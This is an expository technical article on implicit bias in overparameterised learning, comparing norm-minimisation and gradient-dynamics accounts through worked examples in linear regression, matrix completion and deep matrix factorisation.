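# Norm minimisation or gradient dynamics: what determines the solution an overparameterised model learns

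## How training can select one solution among many

A machine learning model is a function with adjustable numbers called parameters. Training searches for parameter values that make the function agree with a set of examples, and the loss measures how far the two disagree. The usual method is gradient descent, which starts from some initial values, computes the direction in which the loss falls fastest, takes a small step that way, and repeats. The length of each step depends on the learning rate, or step size, which the engineer picks beforehand.

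Neural networks often have more parameters than training examples. Such a model is overparameterised, meaning that it has enough free parameters to fit its training data in many different ways. A parameter setting that fits every training example exactly is called an interpolating solution. All interpolating solutions have the same training loss, but two of them can give different outputs for every input outside the training set. Training ends at one of these solutions, and the tendency of a training procedure to reach some rather than others is called implicit bias, or "implicit regularisation" in many papers.

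*Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) reports an experiment in which an image classifier with about 1.65 million parameters was trained on the 50,000 training photographs of CIFAR10, a benchmark with ten classes. Without data augmentation or weight decay, two common safeguards against overfitting, the network fitted every training label and still classified 85.75% of unseen photographs correctly. When random labels replaced the true ones, the same network again fitted all of them, but its accuracy on unseen photographs was 9.78%, about what guessing would give. Such a flexible network could presumably also fit the true labels while misclassifying all other photographs, yet training on the true labels led to a solution that classified most unseen photographs correctly.

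Researchers explain which solution training reaches in two main ways. In the norm account, training selects the smallest solution, by some measure of size that one can specify before training. In the dynamical account, one has to follow the path of training from its starting point to explain where it ends. Both accounts are easiest to see in a problem small enough to solve by hand.

### One equation in two unknowns

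The equation x1 + 2·x2 = 5 amounts to a model with two parameters and a single training example, whose input is (1, 2) and whose target is 5. The interpolating solutions form a line through (5, 0), (3, 1), (1, 2) and (0, 2.5).

Let the loss be half the squared error, ½(x1 + 2·x2 − 5)². Its gradient is the error multiplied by (1, 2), so every step of gradient descent is a multiple of (1, 2). Starting from (0, 0) with a step size of 0.1, the first step leads to (0.5, 1), the second to (0.75, 1.5), and each further step halves the remaining error. The iterates stay on the line spanned by (1, 2) and converge to (1, 2), the only point where that line crosses the line of solutions.

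This endpoint has the smallest Euclidean norm of any solution. The Euclidean or ℓ2 norm is ordinary length, the square root of x1² + x2², which is √5, or about 2.24, for (1, 2). The ℓ1 norm, the sum of the absolute values, ranks the solutions differently. It is 3 for (1, 2) and 2.5 for (0, 2.5), the minimum over all solutions. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, uses the same example with 1 on the right-hand side and notes that the ℓ1 solution is sparser because one of its coordinates is zero.

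The solution depends on the starting point, the algorithm and how the unknowns are written. From (2, −1), gradient descent again moves parallel to (1, 2) and arrives at (3, 1), the solution nearest to (2, −1) but not the shortest. Coordinate descent, which adjusts one unknown at a time, jumps from the origin to (5, 0) if it begins with x1. If the unknowns are written in terms of squared parameters that start small, gradient descent moves towards (0, 2.5), as a later section shows.

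The argument for the two-unknown case carries over to general linear regression. Write the training data as Ax = b, with fewer equations than unknowns. The gradient of the squared loss is Aᵀ(Ax − b), a weighted sum of the rows of A. Gradient descent from zero therefore stays in the row space, the set of all such sums. Suppose it converges to an interpolating solution x*. Any other interpolating solution has the form x* + z, where z is nonzero and Az = 0. This makes z perpendicular to every row of A, and hence to x*. By Pythagoras, ‖x* + z‖² = ‖x*‖² + ‖z‖², so x* has the smallest norm of all interpolating solutions.

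This proof combines a fact of linear algebra with a fact about training. The row space contains exactly one solution, the shortest, and *On the Role of Initialization on the Implicit Bias* (2024) stresses that this holds "regardless of the optimization algorithm". The fact about training is that gradient descent never leaves the row space. Stochastic gradient descent, which computes each step from a few examples at a time, doesn't leave it either. The proof also assumes that training converges. This assumption is harmless for linear regression, because under gradient flow (gradient descent with infinitely small steps) the part of the error that training can remove decays exponentially. For neural networks, whether training reaches zero loss is a separate problem from which zero-loss solution it reaches, and most theorems about implicit bias assume that training does reach zero loss.

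Zhao compares unpenalised gradient descent with ridge regression, which adds an explicit penalty, (λ/2)‖x‖², to the loss. As λ shrinks to zero, the ridge solution approaches the point that gradient descent finds when it starts from the origin. Gradient descent therefore behaves as though the loss included a penalty. This explains much of the appeal of norms, since it raises the hope that every architecture has a similar hidden penalty and that theorists need only identify it.

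### Matrix completion

The question is settled for linear regression, and *Gradient Flow Dynamics and Implicit Bias of Diagonal Linear Networks* (2026) describes linear models as well understood. The standard test case for harder problems is matrix completion, the task of recovering the missing entries of a matrix from the observed ones. Razin and Cohen (2020), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms*, describe it as a prediction problem in which each entry is a data point. The observed entries are the training set, and the average error on the unseen entries is the test error. Matrix completion is a special case of matrix sensing, where each observation is a weighted sum of the matrix's entries.

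The matrix can't be recovered unless it has some structure, and researchers usually assume it has low rank. Any matrix stretches space along perpendicular directions. The stretch factors are its singular values, written σ1, σ2 and so on, and its rank is how many of them are nonzero. In a rank-1 matrix, every row is a multiple of a single row.

Several measures of a matrix's size are computed from its singular values. The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of their squares, which equals the Euclidean norm of the matrix's entries. The nuclear norm is the sum of the singular values. These are the p = 2 and p = 1 cases of the Schatten-p family, (σ1ᵖ + σ2ᵖ + …)^(1/p). For p below 1, the formula gives a quasi-norm, which satisfies the triangle inequality only up to a constant factor. As p falls towards zero, the sum inside the brackets approaches the rank.

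Rank is awkward to track during training because it changes in whole steps, and a matrix very close to rank 1 may still have rank 2. Razin and Cohen therefore also use the effective rank, exp(H), where H = −Σ ρ·ln ρ is the entropy of the proportions ρ1, ρ2 and so on. Each proportion is a singular value divided by the sum of all the singular values. A matrix with two equal nonzero singular values has an effective rank of 2, and if one singular value dominates, the effective rank is just above 1.

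These measures can favour different completions of the same matrix. Suppose the first row is (1, 2) and the second row is (2, w), with w unseen. The table compares three values of w.

| Unseen entry w | Singular values | Rank | Effective rank | Frobenius norm | Nuclear norm | Schatten-½ quasi-norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.56 and 1.56 | 2 | 1.94 | 3.00 | 4.12 | 8.12 |
| 1 | 3 and 1 | 2 | 1.75 | 3.16 | 4.00 | 7.46 |
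| 4 | 5 and 0 | 1 | 1.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 |

The Frobenius norm is smallest at w = 0, the nuclear norm at w = 1, and both the rank and the Schatten-½ quasi-norm at w = 4. The nuclear norm is still the usual substitute for rank, because minimising it is a convex problem, whereas finding the lowest-rank solution is computationally intractable in general. Cohen and Razin (2024) explain in *Lecture Notes on Linear Neural Networks* that the two solutions coincide when the rank is low enough for the number of measurements and the measurements meet a technical condition. Three entries of a two-by-two matrix are too few here, and rival theories of implicit bias make different predictions in data-poor cases of this kind.

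Gradient descent on the entries themselves leaves the unseen entry w at its starting value, because the loss does not depend on w and so the gradient with respect to w is zero. If all the entries start at zero, gradient descent reaches the completion with the smallest Frobenius norm, by the same argument as for linear regression. Gunasekar, Woodworth and colleagues (2017) use this case as a warm-up in *Implicit Regularization in Matrix Factorization*.

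Matrix factorisation writes the matrix as a product, W = W2·W1, and trains the two factors. Each row of W2 contributes to a whole row of W and each column of W1 to a whole column, so fitting an observed entry also changes unseen ones. The product is equivalent to a linear neural network, which has no nonlinearity between its layers. Two factors give two layers, and longer products correspond to deeper networks. A narrow layer between the factors would cap the rank of W, but the experiments of interest here leave it wide. In *Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization*, Arora, Hu and colleagues (2019) completed 100-by-100 matrices of rank 5 and 10 using layers 100 units wide. At depth 2, such a model has 20,000 parameters for 10,000 entries and can represent a matrix of full rank.

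Theorists usually replace gradient descent with gradient flow, the solution of the differential equation dθ/dt = −∇L(θ), where θ stands for all the parameters and L for the loss. This removes the step size, which makes the problem easier to analyse but less realistic. Bartolomaeus and Rauhut (2026), in *Implicit Bias of (Stochastic) Gradient Descent on Deep Linear Diagonal Networks*, restore finite steps for one simple family of networks and measure how much these steps alter the bias.

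The starting point needs more care than in regression because if all the factors are zero, the gradient of their product is zero too, and training never begins. So one starts from a fixed matrix multiplied by a small number α, the initialisation scale, and asks what happens as α shrinks. The order of the limits matters in the formal statements. Training first runs to its end for a given α, and then α goes to zero.

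### Exact statements of the two accounts

The norm account claims that there is a norm R, fixed before anyone sees the data, such that for every training set on which training converges to an interpolating solution, that solution has the smallest R of all interpolating solutions. R may depend on the architecture and the optimiser. Some versions also allow quasi-norms, and others allow any function of the parameters. For linear regression initialised at zero, R is the Euclidean norm. For two-factor matrix factorisation with a small initialisation, Gunasekar and colleagues conjectured that R is the nuclear norm.

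Saying that training minimises a function R is informative only if R is fixed before the data is seen, because every solution minimises some function. For example, the point where training ended minimises the function that is 0 there and 1 everywhere else. *Implicit Regularization in ReLU Networks with the Square Loss* (Vardi and Shamir, 2020) uses this construction to show that a regulariser explains nothing if it may depend on the data in an arbitrary way. A constant R can be fixed in advance, but it is also uninformative because every solution minimises it.

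In *Limitation of Characterizing Implicit Regularization by Data-independent Functions*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2022) formalise these observations by defining two senses in which a function G(θ, θ0) of the endpoint and the starting point can characterise the bias. In the strict sense, for every data set and every starting point, gradient flow ends at the unique minimiser of G among the parameter settings with the lowest loss. In the weak sense, the endpoint need only be one of the minimisers, so constant functions also qualify. Linear regression meets the strict definition with G equal to the distance between θ and θ0, and the run above from (2, −1) to (3, 1) is an example.

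Understood this way, the norm account is a strong claim that is easy to test. One data set is enough to refute a proposed norm, if training on it converges to an interpolating solution that does not minimise that norm.

In the dynamical account, the solution must be predicted from the path of training, including its starting point and step size. Arora and colleagues came to this view because they suspected that no simple norm would describe matrix factorisation and that a detailed analysis of the trajectory might be necessary. The main conjecture of *An entropy formula for the Deep Linear Network* (2025) is that implicit bias is a dynamic phenomenon that originates in the geometry of gradient fields.

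The dynamical account also has a trivial version. Under gradient flow, the model, the data and the starting point determine the whole path, so the path always "explains" the endpoint, and anyone can find the endpoint by running the training. To be a theory rather than a detailed description of one run, the account must derive some property of the endpoint before the run, such as an effective rank close to 1, from an equation that holds for many data sets. It must also show that the path is needed, meaning that no fixed function of the endpoint would explain the solution equally well. This account is harder to state than the norm account and also harder to prove wrong, which is a reason to expect more of its predictions.

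Norm minimisation and gradient dynamics are sometimes compatible explanations. The proof for linear regression shows that the path of gradient descent never leaves the row space, so the starting point is the only detail of the path needed to identify the solution. Much of the dispute is over how often this kind of simplification is possible.

### The size of the parameters, the size of the function, and generalisation

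"Smallest norm" can refer to the parameters or to the function they compute, and the parameter norm can change while the function stays the same. *Representation Costs in Data Science* (Ongie and Parhi, 2026) gives the example of a single ReLU neuron, which outputs v·max(0, w·x), where x is the input and v and w are parameters. Dividing v by 10 and multiplying w by 10 leaves the function unchanged, but if v and w both start with length 1, the sum of squared parameters rises from 2 to 100.01. The same function can therefore have parameters of any size above a minimum.

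Ongie and Parhi measure a function by its representation cost, the smallest parameter penalty among all parameter settings that compute it. For a product of two numbers, w = a·b, the penalty ½(a² + b²) is at least |w|, with equality when a and b have the same magnitude. The same calculation for matrices turns the squared Frobenius norms of two factors into the nuclear norm of their product, and for L factors into a Schatten quasi-norm with p = 2/L. These results concern explicit penalties, so they don't prove the norm account for matrix factorisation. Penalising large weights pushes the nuclear norm down, but gradient descent without a penalty need not find the parameters with the smallest norm for a given function, or the function with the lowest representation cost overall.

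Whether the selected solution generalises depends on the true rule as well as on the implicit bias. In the two-unknown problem, gradient descent from zero returns (1, 2) whether the true rule is (1, 2) or (0, 2.5). In the first case its predictions are right for every input, but in the second it predicts 1 for the input (1, 0), where the correct value is 0. Arora and colleagues therefore ask for a description of implicit bias that does not use validation data, since otherwise "implicit regularisation" would be only another name for good test results. The lecture notes *Applying statistical learning theory to deep learning* (2023) state that a preference for small norms helps if a solution of small norm describes reality.

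Some evidence suggests that the norm is only loosely related to test error, even where the norm is known exactly. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* reports minimum-norm solutions for a model linear in its parameters on MNIST, a benchmark of handwritten digits. On raw images the norm was about 220 and the test error 1.2%. After a wavelet transform the norm rose to 390 and the error fell to 0.6%. The comparison shows that one cannot rank models by the norm alone, though it leaves open whether larger-norm solutions do better on the same data, because the transform changes the problem as well as the solution.

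Dauber, Feder and colleagues (2020), in *Can Implicit Bias Explain Generalization?*, go further by constructing a convex learning problem on which stochastic gradient descent provably generalises. They show that for any reasonable regulariser, even one tailored to the data distribution, a large set of solutions has the same training loss and penalty as the one stochastic gradient descent finds, and that a learner who picked arbitrarily from this set would fail to generalise. Razin and Cohen reply that implicit bias comes from the optimiser and the model together, so failures on specially designed objectives like this one are to be expected. Their reply leaves open whether the norm account holds for the models people actually train. Matrix factorisation was the first of these on which theorists seriously tested it.

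## Norm minimisation: the conjecture and the cases where it is proved

A norm can explain good predictions if training reaches an interpolating solution, that solution has the smallest norm of all interpolating solutions, and solutions with a small norm predict unseen data well. For two-factor matrix factorisation with the nuclear norm, the contested condition is that training finds the smallest norm, because good theorems support the other two.

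The loss is not convex in the factors, so gradient descent could in principle stall at a poor local minimum. Gunasekar and colleagues rely on earlier proofs that this almost never happens when the factors are as wide as the matrix, because every local minimum is then a global one and gradient descent converges to a local minimum from almost every starting point. *Connectivity Shapes Implicit Regularization in Matrix Factorization Models for Matrix Completion* (Bai, Zhao and Zhang, 2024) proves that, for matrix completion with two separate factors, every point where the gradient is zero is either a global minimum or a saddle with a direction along which the loss decreases.

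The link between a small nuclear norm and good prediction comes from signal processing. In *Guaranteed Minimum-Rank Solutions of Linear Matrix Equations via Nuclear Norm Minimization*, Recht, Fazel and Parrilo (2007) show that minimising the nuclear norm recovers a p-by-q matrix of rank r, with high probability, from a number of random measurements proportional to r(p + q)·log(pq). They tried this on a 46-by-81 image of the MIT logo, which has rank 5 and 3,726 entries, and recovered it perfectly once they had about 1,200 measurements.

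### The conjecture

Gunasekar and colleagues work with positive semidefinite matrices, which are symmetric and have no negative eigenvalues. The singular values of such a matrix are its eigenvalues, so its nuclear norm is its trace, the sum of its diagonal entries. They write the matrix as X = UUᵀ, where X and U are both n-by-n, and train U. Each measurement has the form yᵢ = ⟨Aᵢ, X⟩, where Aᵢ is a known symmetric matrix and ⟨Aᵢ, X⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries. Restricting the problem to this symmetric form loses little generality, because a general matrix with two separate factors fits into the corner of a larger positive semidefinite one, and gradient flow on the two factors is the same as gradient flow on the larger problem.

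Let X∞(α) be the endpoint, as time goes to infinity, of gradient flow started from αX_init, where X_init is any full-rank matrix. The conjecture is that if X∞(α) has a limit as α goes to zero, and that limit fits all the measurements, then it has the smallest nuclear norm of all positive semidefinite matrices that fit them.

The two limits can't be swapped. Training that starts at zero stays there, so taking α to zero first would always give the zero matrix. The starting matrix needs full rank because gradient flow multiplies X on both sides by invertible matrices, which leaves its rank unchanged at every finite time, so a start of rank 1 could never lead to a solution of rank 2. From a full-rank start, X can become low rank only in the limit, where some of its eigenvalues vanish.

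### Experiments on small and large problems

The main experiments use 50-by-50 matrices and random measurements of a planted matrix of rank 2. A symmetric matrix of this size has 1,275 free entries, and there are only 3nr = 300 measurements, so many matrices fit the data. Gunasekar and colleagues also ran gradient descent on X itself, projecting back to the positive semidefinite matrices. This method reached zero loss but reconstructed the planted matrix poorly. Gradient descent on U, from a small start and with small steps, reconstructed it well, even though U was a full 50-by-50 matrix. The result was similar for a planted matrix of full rank with quickly decaying eigenvalues.

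They then cut the number of measurements to nr/4 = 25, far too few to recover the planted matrix by any method. The solutions still had a low nuclear norm. This case matters more for the conjecture than the successful recoveries, since it tests which solution training reaches when the planted matrix cannot be recovered.

Gunasekar and colleagues also computed the minimum nuclear norm. When U started with a Frobenius norm of 10⁻⁴ and the step size was 10⁻³, the nuclear norm of the trained solution was almost equal to this minimum. Other starting norms and step sizes led to other solutions, which is why the conjecture is about limits.

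In further experiments, some of them on matrix completion, a visible gap remained in places even at a starting norm of 10⁻⁴. The gap might come from the finite start or from numerical error, and Gunasekar and colleagues acknowledged that it might also mean the conjecture was too strong. Their experiment with MovieLens, a set of about 100,000 film ratings by 943 users, has a gap of this kind:

| Solution | Nuclear norm | Test error |
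|---|---|---|
| Smallest nuclear norm | 8,391 | 0.288 |
| Gradient descent on the factors | 8,876 | 0.263 |
| Projected gradient descent on the matrix | 20,912 | 1.000 |

Gradient descent on the factors reached a solution whose nuclear norm was about 6% above the minimum, and this solution predicted the held-out ratings better than the minimum-norm solution did. The run is weak evidence against the conjecture because its step size was fairly large, but one would expect the same pattern if training were minimising something other than the nuclear norm.

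Gunasekar and colleagues ran the most systematic test, a grid search over 3-by-3 symmetric matrices with four of the six distinct entries observed. The four entries can be chosen in 15 ways, and each took ten values between −1 and 1, giving 150,000 problems. They discarded those with no positive semidefinite completion and solved the rest numerically. With starting norms of 10⁻³ and 10⁻⁵, most solutions had norms close to the minimum, and the largest deviation was small enough to be numerical error. With a starting norm of 1, this agreement no longer held. The conjecture was reasonable on this evidence, but it is false in full generality, as Zhao notes and the next section explains.

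### The proof when the measurements commute

Gunasekar and colleagues proved the conjecture for measurement matrices that commute, meaning that AᵢAⱼ = AⱼAᵢ for every pair, and for a start at a multiple of the identity matrix. Let rᵢ be the current error on measurement i, and let R be the sum of all rᵢAᵢ. Leaving out a constant factor, gradient flow on U moves X according to

dX/dt = −RX − XR.

If the measurement matrices commute, this equation has the closed-form solution

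X(t) = exp(S)·X(0)·exp(S), where S = Σ sᵢAᵢ and sᵢ = −∫ rᵢ dt.

The exponential of a symmetric matrix keeps its eigenvectors and replaces each eigenvalue a by eᵃ. The training history now affects the solution only through one number per measurement, the accumulated error sᵢ.

Let U start at α times the identity, so that X starts at α² times the identity. Commuting symmetric matrices share a set of eigenvectors, and X keeps these eigenvectors throughout training. If S has eigenvalue aₖ on the k-th of them, X has eigenvalue λₖ = α²·exp(2aₖ). With β = ln(1/α), this becomes

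λₖ = exp(2β(aₖ/β − 1)).

As α shrinks, β grows without bound. An eigenvalue λₖ can approach a positive number only if aₖ/β approaches 1. If λₖ approaches zero, aₖ/β is eventually below 1. The matrix M = S/β is a weighted sum of the measurement matrices with weights νᵢ = sᵢ/β. In the limit, M has no eigenvalue above 1, and every eigenvector of the solution X̂ with a positive eigenvalue is an eigenvector of M with eigenvalue 1.

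These are the optimality conditions for the smallest nuclear norm. To check this, take any other positive semidefinite matrix X that fits the data. No eigenvalue of M exceeds 1, so the trace of X is at least ⟨M, X⟩, which equals Σ νᵢyᵢ because X fits every measurement. The trace of X̂ is exactly Σ νᵢyᵢ, so it is no larger than the trace of X.

A two-by-two example illustrates the limit. Suppose the off-diagonal entry is 1 and both diagonal entries are unseen. The theorem applies because the only measurement matrix commutes with itself. The closed form gives both diagonal entries as √(1 + α⁴), so the trace is 2.83 for α = 1, 2.06 for α = 0.5 and 2.0001 for α = 0.1. The smallest possible trace is 2, because a positive semidefinite completion needs diagonal entries whose product is at least 1. Completions with diagonal entries c and 1/c have rank 1 for every positive c, so minimising the rank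 would not give a unique solution here, but minimising the nuclear norm gives c = 1.

The proof does not depend on how the errors change during training, provided they end in a perfect fit, so the theorem also holds if each step uses only some of the measurements. In this respect the proof resembles the one for linear regression, where the iterates never leave the row space. Here, however, the set of reachable matrices is curved, and steps of finite length leave it. Momentum, a common variant of gradient descent that reuses past gradients, also leaves this set, whereas in linear regression it keeps the iterates in the row space.

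When the measurements don't commute, exp(A₁)·exp(A₂) generally differs from exp(A₁ + A₂), so the result depends on the order in which training corrects its errors as well as on their accumulated total. Small moves along A₁, A₂, −A₁ and −A₂ in turn produce a net movement in a new direction, given by A₁A₂ − A₂A₁, much as a driver shifts a car sideways by steering while going forwards and backwards. Two measurements are generally enough to generate every direction this way, so for any positive semidefinite matrix, some artificial sequence of errors would steer X towards it. A proof would therefore have to use the errors that training actually produces. Gunasekar and colleagues expected these errors to vary so smoothly that the extra movement would become negligible as α went to zero, and their simulations were consistent with this.

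Few problems of practical interest have commuting measurements. Chou, Maly and Rauhut (2026), in *Compressive Sensing*, point out that at most d linearly independent d-by-d measurement matrices can commute, while identifying even a rank-1 matrix takes at least 2d − 1 measurements. In matrix completion, the measurement matrices of two observed entries in the same row or column do not commute, so the theorem covers only problems with at most one observed entry in each row. People rarely try to complete a matrix from so few entries.

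Bai and colleagues extend the guarantee to some completion problems whose measurements do not commute. Their theorem applies when the observed entries form complete blocks that share no rows or columns. One of their examples is a 3-by-3 matrix with the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) observed in the top left corner, a 5 observed in the bottom right corner, and everything else missing. Gradient descent from a small initialisation reached the smallest possible nuclear norm, 10.83, even though completions of lower rank exist. The guarantee no longer applies if another observed entry connects the two blocks.

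### Recovery from random measurements

A second line of proof drops commutation and assumes instead that the measurements nearly preserve the size of every low-rank matrix. A set of m measurement matrices has the restricted isometry property for rank r, with constant δ, if every matrix X of rank at most r satisfies

(1 − δ)‖X‖² ≤ (1/m)·Σ ⟨Aᵢ, X⟩² ≤ (1 + δ)‖X‖²,

where ‖X‖ is the Frobenius norm. Measurement matrices with random Gaussian entries have this property with high probability if there are enough of them.

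Li, Ma and Zhang (2017), in *Algorithmic Regularization in Over-parameterized Matrix Sensing and Neural Networks with Quadratic Activations*, use this property to prove that gradient descent on a full-size U recovers a planted d-by-d matrix X* of rank r. The number of measurements must grow like d·r², up to logarithmic factors and a factor that depends on how unequal the nonzero eigenvalues of X* are. The theorem sets upper bounds on α and the step size η, rather than taking them to zero, and guarantees a squared error of order α√d throughout a window of training steps. When the nonzero eigenvalues are all equal, the window runs from about ln(d/α)/η to about 1/(η√(dα)) steps, ignoring constants. For d = 100 and α = 10⁻¹⁰, that is from about 28/η to 10,000/η steps, so the stopping time does not have to be chosen precisely.

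The proof tracks U through training. Each step multiplies U by I − ηE, where E is an estimate of the error UUᵀ − X* computed from the measurements. By the restricted isometry property, E behaves like the true error as long as UUᵀ has approximately low rank. From a small initialisation, U grows quickly in the directions of X* and slowly in all others, so UUᵀ stays approximately low-rank and E stays accurate. Training then proceeds almost as if every entry of X* were observed. The argument needs the factorisation because it slows growth in the other directions. Gradient descent on X itself, from an equally small initialisation, converges to a solution that does not generalise.

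Li and colleagues contrast this with the commuting case. In the commuting proof, the measurement matrices determine the set the iterates stay in, and the values yᵢ do not affect it. In their own proof, the iterates stay among matrices of roughly the lowest rank that can fit the values. The argument is about the rank of the iterates, and the nuclear norm enters only because X* also happens to minimise it. Later proofs cover two separate factors that start from random Gaussian entries. Chou and colleagues list the extension to three or more layers as an open problem.

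As Li and colleagues claim, their theorem formally solves the conjecture under the restricted isometry property, but it cannot show that training minimises the nuclear norm rather than the rank. If the measurements nearly preserve all matrices of rank up to 2r, X* is the only matrix of rank at most r that fits them. The difference between two such matrices would have rank at most 2r and all its measurements would be zero, which the condition rules out. Recht and colleagues prove that under a somewhat stronger version of the condition, X* is also the matrix with the smallest nuclear norm that fits. Minimising the rank and minimising the nuclear norm then give the same matrix, so successful recovery supports both explanations equally. Arora and colleagues make this objection to using the theorem as evidence for the conjecture.

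For some kinds of measurement, recovery is even weaker evidence about training. Suppose some weighted sum of the measurement matrices equals the identity. All positive semidefinite solutions then have the same trace and hence the same nuclear norm, so if the minimiser is unique, it is the only solution. *Implicit regularization and solution uniqueness in over-parameterized matrix sensing* (Geyer, Kyrillidis and Kalev, 2018) generalises this argument to random measurement matrices that are positive definite. *Rank-One Measurements of Low-Rank PSD Matrices Have Small Feasible Sets* (Roddenberry, Segarra and Kyrillidis, 2020) reaches a similar conclusion for measurement matrices of rank 1. In these problems any algorithm that fits the data recovers the planted matrix, so implicit bias is not needed to explain the recovery. In the 50-by-50 experiments, however, the solution was not unique, since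 projected gradient descent fitted the same 300 measurements with a different positive semidefinite matrix.

Distinguishing nuclear norm minimisation from rank minimisation requires problems with too few measurements for recovery. The experiment with 25 measurements is one such problem, but Gunasekar and colleagues plotted only its reconstruction error and nuclear norm. Arora and colleagues suspected that the effective rank was unusually low wherever the nuclear norm was above its minimum.

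### Factor norms and the effect of depth

The nuclear norm was a natural candidate partly because it is the representation cost of a product of two factors:

‖W‖ₙᵤ꜀ₗₑₐᵣ = the minimum of ½(‖L‖² + ‖R‖²) over all L and R with LRᵀ = W.

The matrix with rows (1, 2) and (2, 4) has one nonzero singular value, 5. If L and R are both the column vector (1, 2), half the sum of their squared norms is ½(5 + 5) = 5.

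Recht and colleagues prove the identity through semidefinite programming, but there is a shorter proof. Let W = PΣQᵀ be the singular value decomposition, where Σ is the diagonal matrix of nonzero singular values. The factors L = P√Σ and R = Q√Σ reach the claimed minimum, because the squared Frobenius norm of each is the sum of the singular values. No other factors give a smaller value, because for any L and R with W = LRᵀ, the sum of the singular values is the trace of (PᵀL)(QᵀR)ᵀ, which is at most ‖L‖·‖R‖ by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality and therefore at most ½(‖L‖² + ‖R‖²).

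For a product of L factors, the smallest possible average of the squared factor norms is Σ σₖ^(2/L), the sum that defines the Schatten quasi-norm with p = 2/L. Giving each factor the singular values σₖ^(1/L) achieves this value. No factorisation gives a smaller average, because an inequality due to Horn shows that Σ σₖ^(2/L) is at most the sum over k of the products of the factors' k-th singular values, each product raised to the power 2/L. By the inequality between geometric and arithmetic means, each term in that sum is at most the average of the squared k-th singular values. As depth grows, the exponent 2/L tends to zero, so the minimum approaches the rank.

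Gradient flow keeps the difference between Wⱼ₊₁ᵀWⱼ₊₁ and WⱼWⱼᵀ constant for each pair of neighbouring factors. If all factors start near zero, the difference stays near zero, and the factors share the singular values of the product almost equally. Training from a small start therefore ends with nearly the smallest factors that can produce the matrix it has reached. But this conservation law holds whatever the product is, so it gives no reason to expect training to reach the matrix for which these factors are smallest overall. By the identity above, that matrix would minimise the nuclear norm at depth 2 and the Schatten-2/L quasi-norm at depth L. Weight decay, an explicit penalty on the factors, does give a reason to expect that matrix, as a later section discusses.

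Arora and colleagues showed that the guess is wrong for training without a penalty. They extended the commuting theorem to every depth and found the nuclear norm each time. With N factors that all start at α times the identity, each eigenvalue wₖ of the product obeys

dwₖ/dt = −N·wₖ^(2 − 2/N)·ρₖ,

where ρₖ is the k-th eigenvalue of R, the error-weighted sum of the measurement matrices. For N of at least 3 the solution is

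wₖ = αᴺ·(1 − mₖ)^(−N/(N − 2)),

where mₖ is an eigenvalue of a weighted sum of the measurement matrices and is always below 1. As α goes to zero, wₖ can stay positive only if mₖ approaches 1. These are the same optimality conditions as at depth 2. Depth turns the exponential into a power and so changes how the eigenvalues grow, but the limit still has the smallest nuclear norm.

A 3-by-3 example shows that training need not minimise a Schatten quasi-norm. The measurements require the first two diagonal entries to be equal and the third to be smaller by 1. The smallest possible trace is 2, and training from a multiple of the identity leads to the matrix with diagonal (1, 1, 0) and zeros elsewhere. The measurements don't constrain the off-diagonal entries, so the zeros in positions (1, 2) and (2, 1) can be replaced by a number ε between −1 and 1. The eigenvalues are then 1 + ε, 1 − ε and 0,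 and their sum is still 2. But the sum of their 2/3 powers falls from 2 at ε = 0 to 1.94 at ε = 0.5 and 1.59 at ε = 1, where the rank is 1. The trained solution is therefore not even a local minimum of the Schatten quasi-norm for any p below 1, and it does not have the lowest rank.

In the same example, the nuclear norm is 2 for every ε, so it doesn't determine the solution. At depth 2, the closed-form path determines it from the starting point. The path scales the entries of X so that the off-diagonal entry, divided by the square root of the product of the two diagonal entries, keeps its initial value. Starting at a multiple of the identity leads to ε = 0, while starting where this ratio is 0.5 leads to ε = 0.5. Both endpoints are consistent with the conjecture, so it can't predict which one training reaches without the starting point.

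If a single norm describes matrix factorisation at each depth, the commuting theorem makes the nuclear norm the natural candidate at every depth. Depth should then not affect which matrices training recovers, at least when the initial weights are small enough. Chou and colleagues used small initial weights and tried to recover 20-by-20 matrices of rank 2 from Gaussian measurements. Networks with three and four layers succeeded with close to 76 measurements, the number of free parameters in such a matrix, while networks with two layers needed considerably more.

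## Matrix completion problems where training does not minimise a norm

Arora and colleagues found in 2019 that extra layers also help in matrix completion. They then compared trained matrices directly with the completions that have the smallest nuclear norm.

### Experiments with few observed entries

Their targets were random 100-by-100 matrices of rank 5 and rank 10. They revealed randomly chosen entries, varying the number in steps of 250, and fitted these entries with products of two, three and four full-width factors. The initial weights were Gaussian with standard deviation 10⁻³, the learning rate was also 10⁻³, and each run ended when the loss fell below 10⁻⁶ or after a million steps. They used a convex solver to find the completion with the smallest nuclear norm for the same entries. Specifying a matrix of this size takes 975 numbers at rank 5 and 1,900 at rank 10.

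With many observed entries, every method returned the true matrix. With fewer entries, the completion with the smallest nuclear norm was no longer the true matrix. The trained matrices consistently had a higher nuclear norm, a lower effective rank and a smaller error on the unseen entries than that completion. The difference was larger at depth 3 than at depth 2, and depth 4 looked the same as depth 3. Arora and colleagues found the same pattern when they replaced single entries with random Gaussian measurements.

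The conjecture concerns the limit of small steps and small starting weights, which these runs may not have reached. Arora and colleagues tested the effect of reducing both. Smaller learning rates made no noticeable difference. Dividing the initial standard deviation by 2 and by 4 left the deeper models unchanged but strengthened the tendency towards low rank at depth 2. Over the range they tested, the trend therefore went against the conjecture. They thought that depth 2 might eventually match depth 3, but only with starting weights far smaller than practitioners use.

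No run with finite weights can refute a claim about a limit, however. That takes a problem simple enough to solve exactly.

### A two-by-two problem in which norm and rank conflict

Razin and Cohen found a problem with one unseen entry in which a small norm and a low rank require opposite completions. The first row is (w, 1), with w unseen, and the second row is (1, 0). Every completion has determinant w·0 − 1·1 = −1, so none has rank 1. The two singular values multiply to 1 and differ by |w|:

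| Unseen entry w | Singular values | Nuclear norm | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 and 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 1.62 and 0.62 | 2.24 | 1.80 |
| 10 | 10.10 and 0.10 | 10.20 | 1.06 |
| 100 | 100.01 and 0.01 | 100.02 | 1.001 |

The nuclear norm and every other Schatten norm or quasi-norm are smallest at w = 0, where the effective rank is largest. Some other norm might be smallest at a different w, but by the triangle inequality every norm grows in proportion to |w| once |w| is large, so its minimiser lies in a bounded interval. Training that minimises any norm must therefore keep w bounded, whereas bringing the effective rank down to 1 requires |w| to grow without limit.

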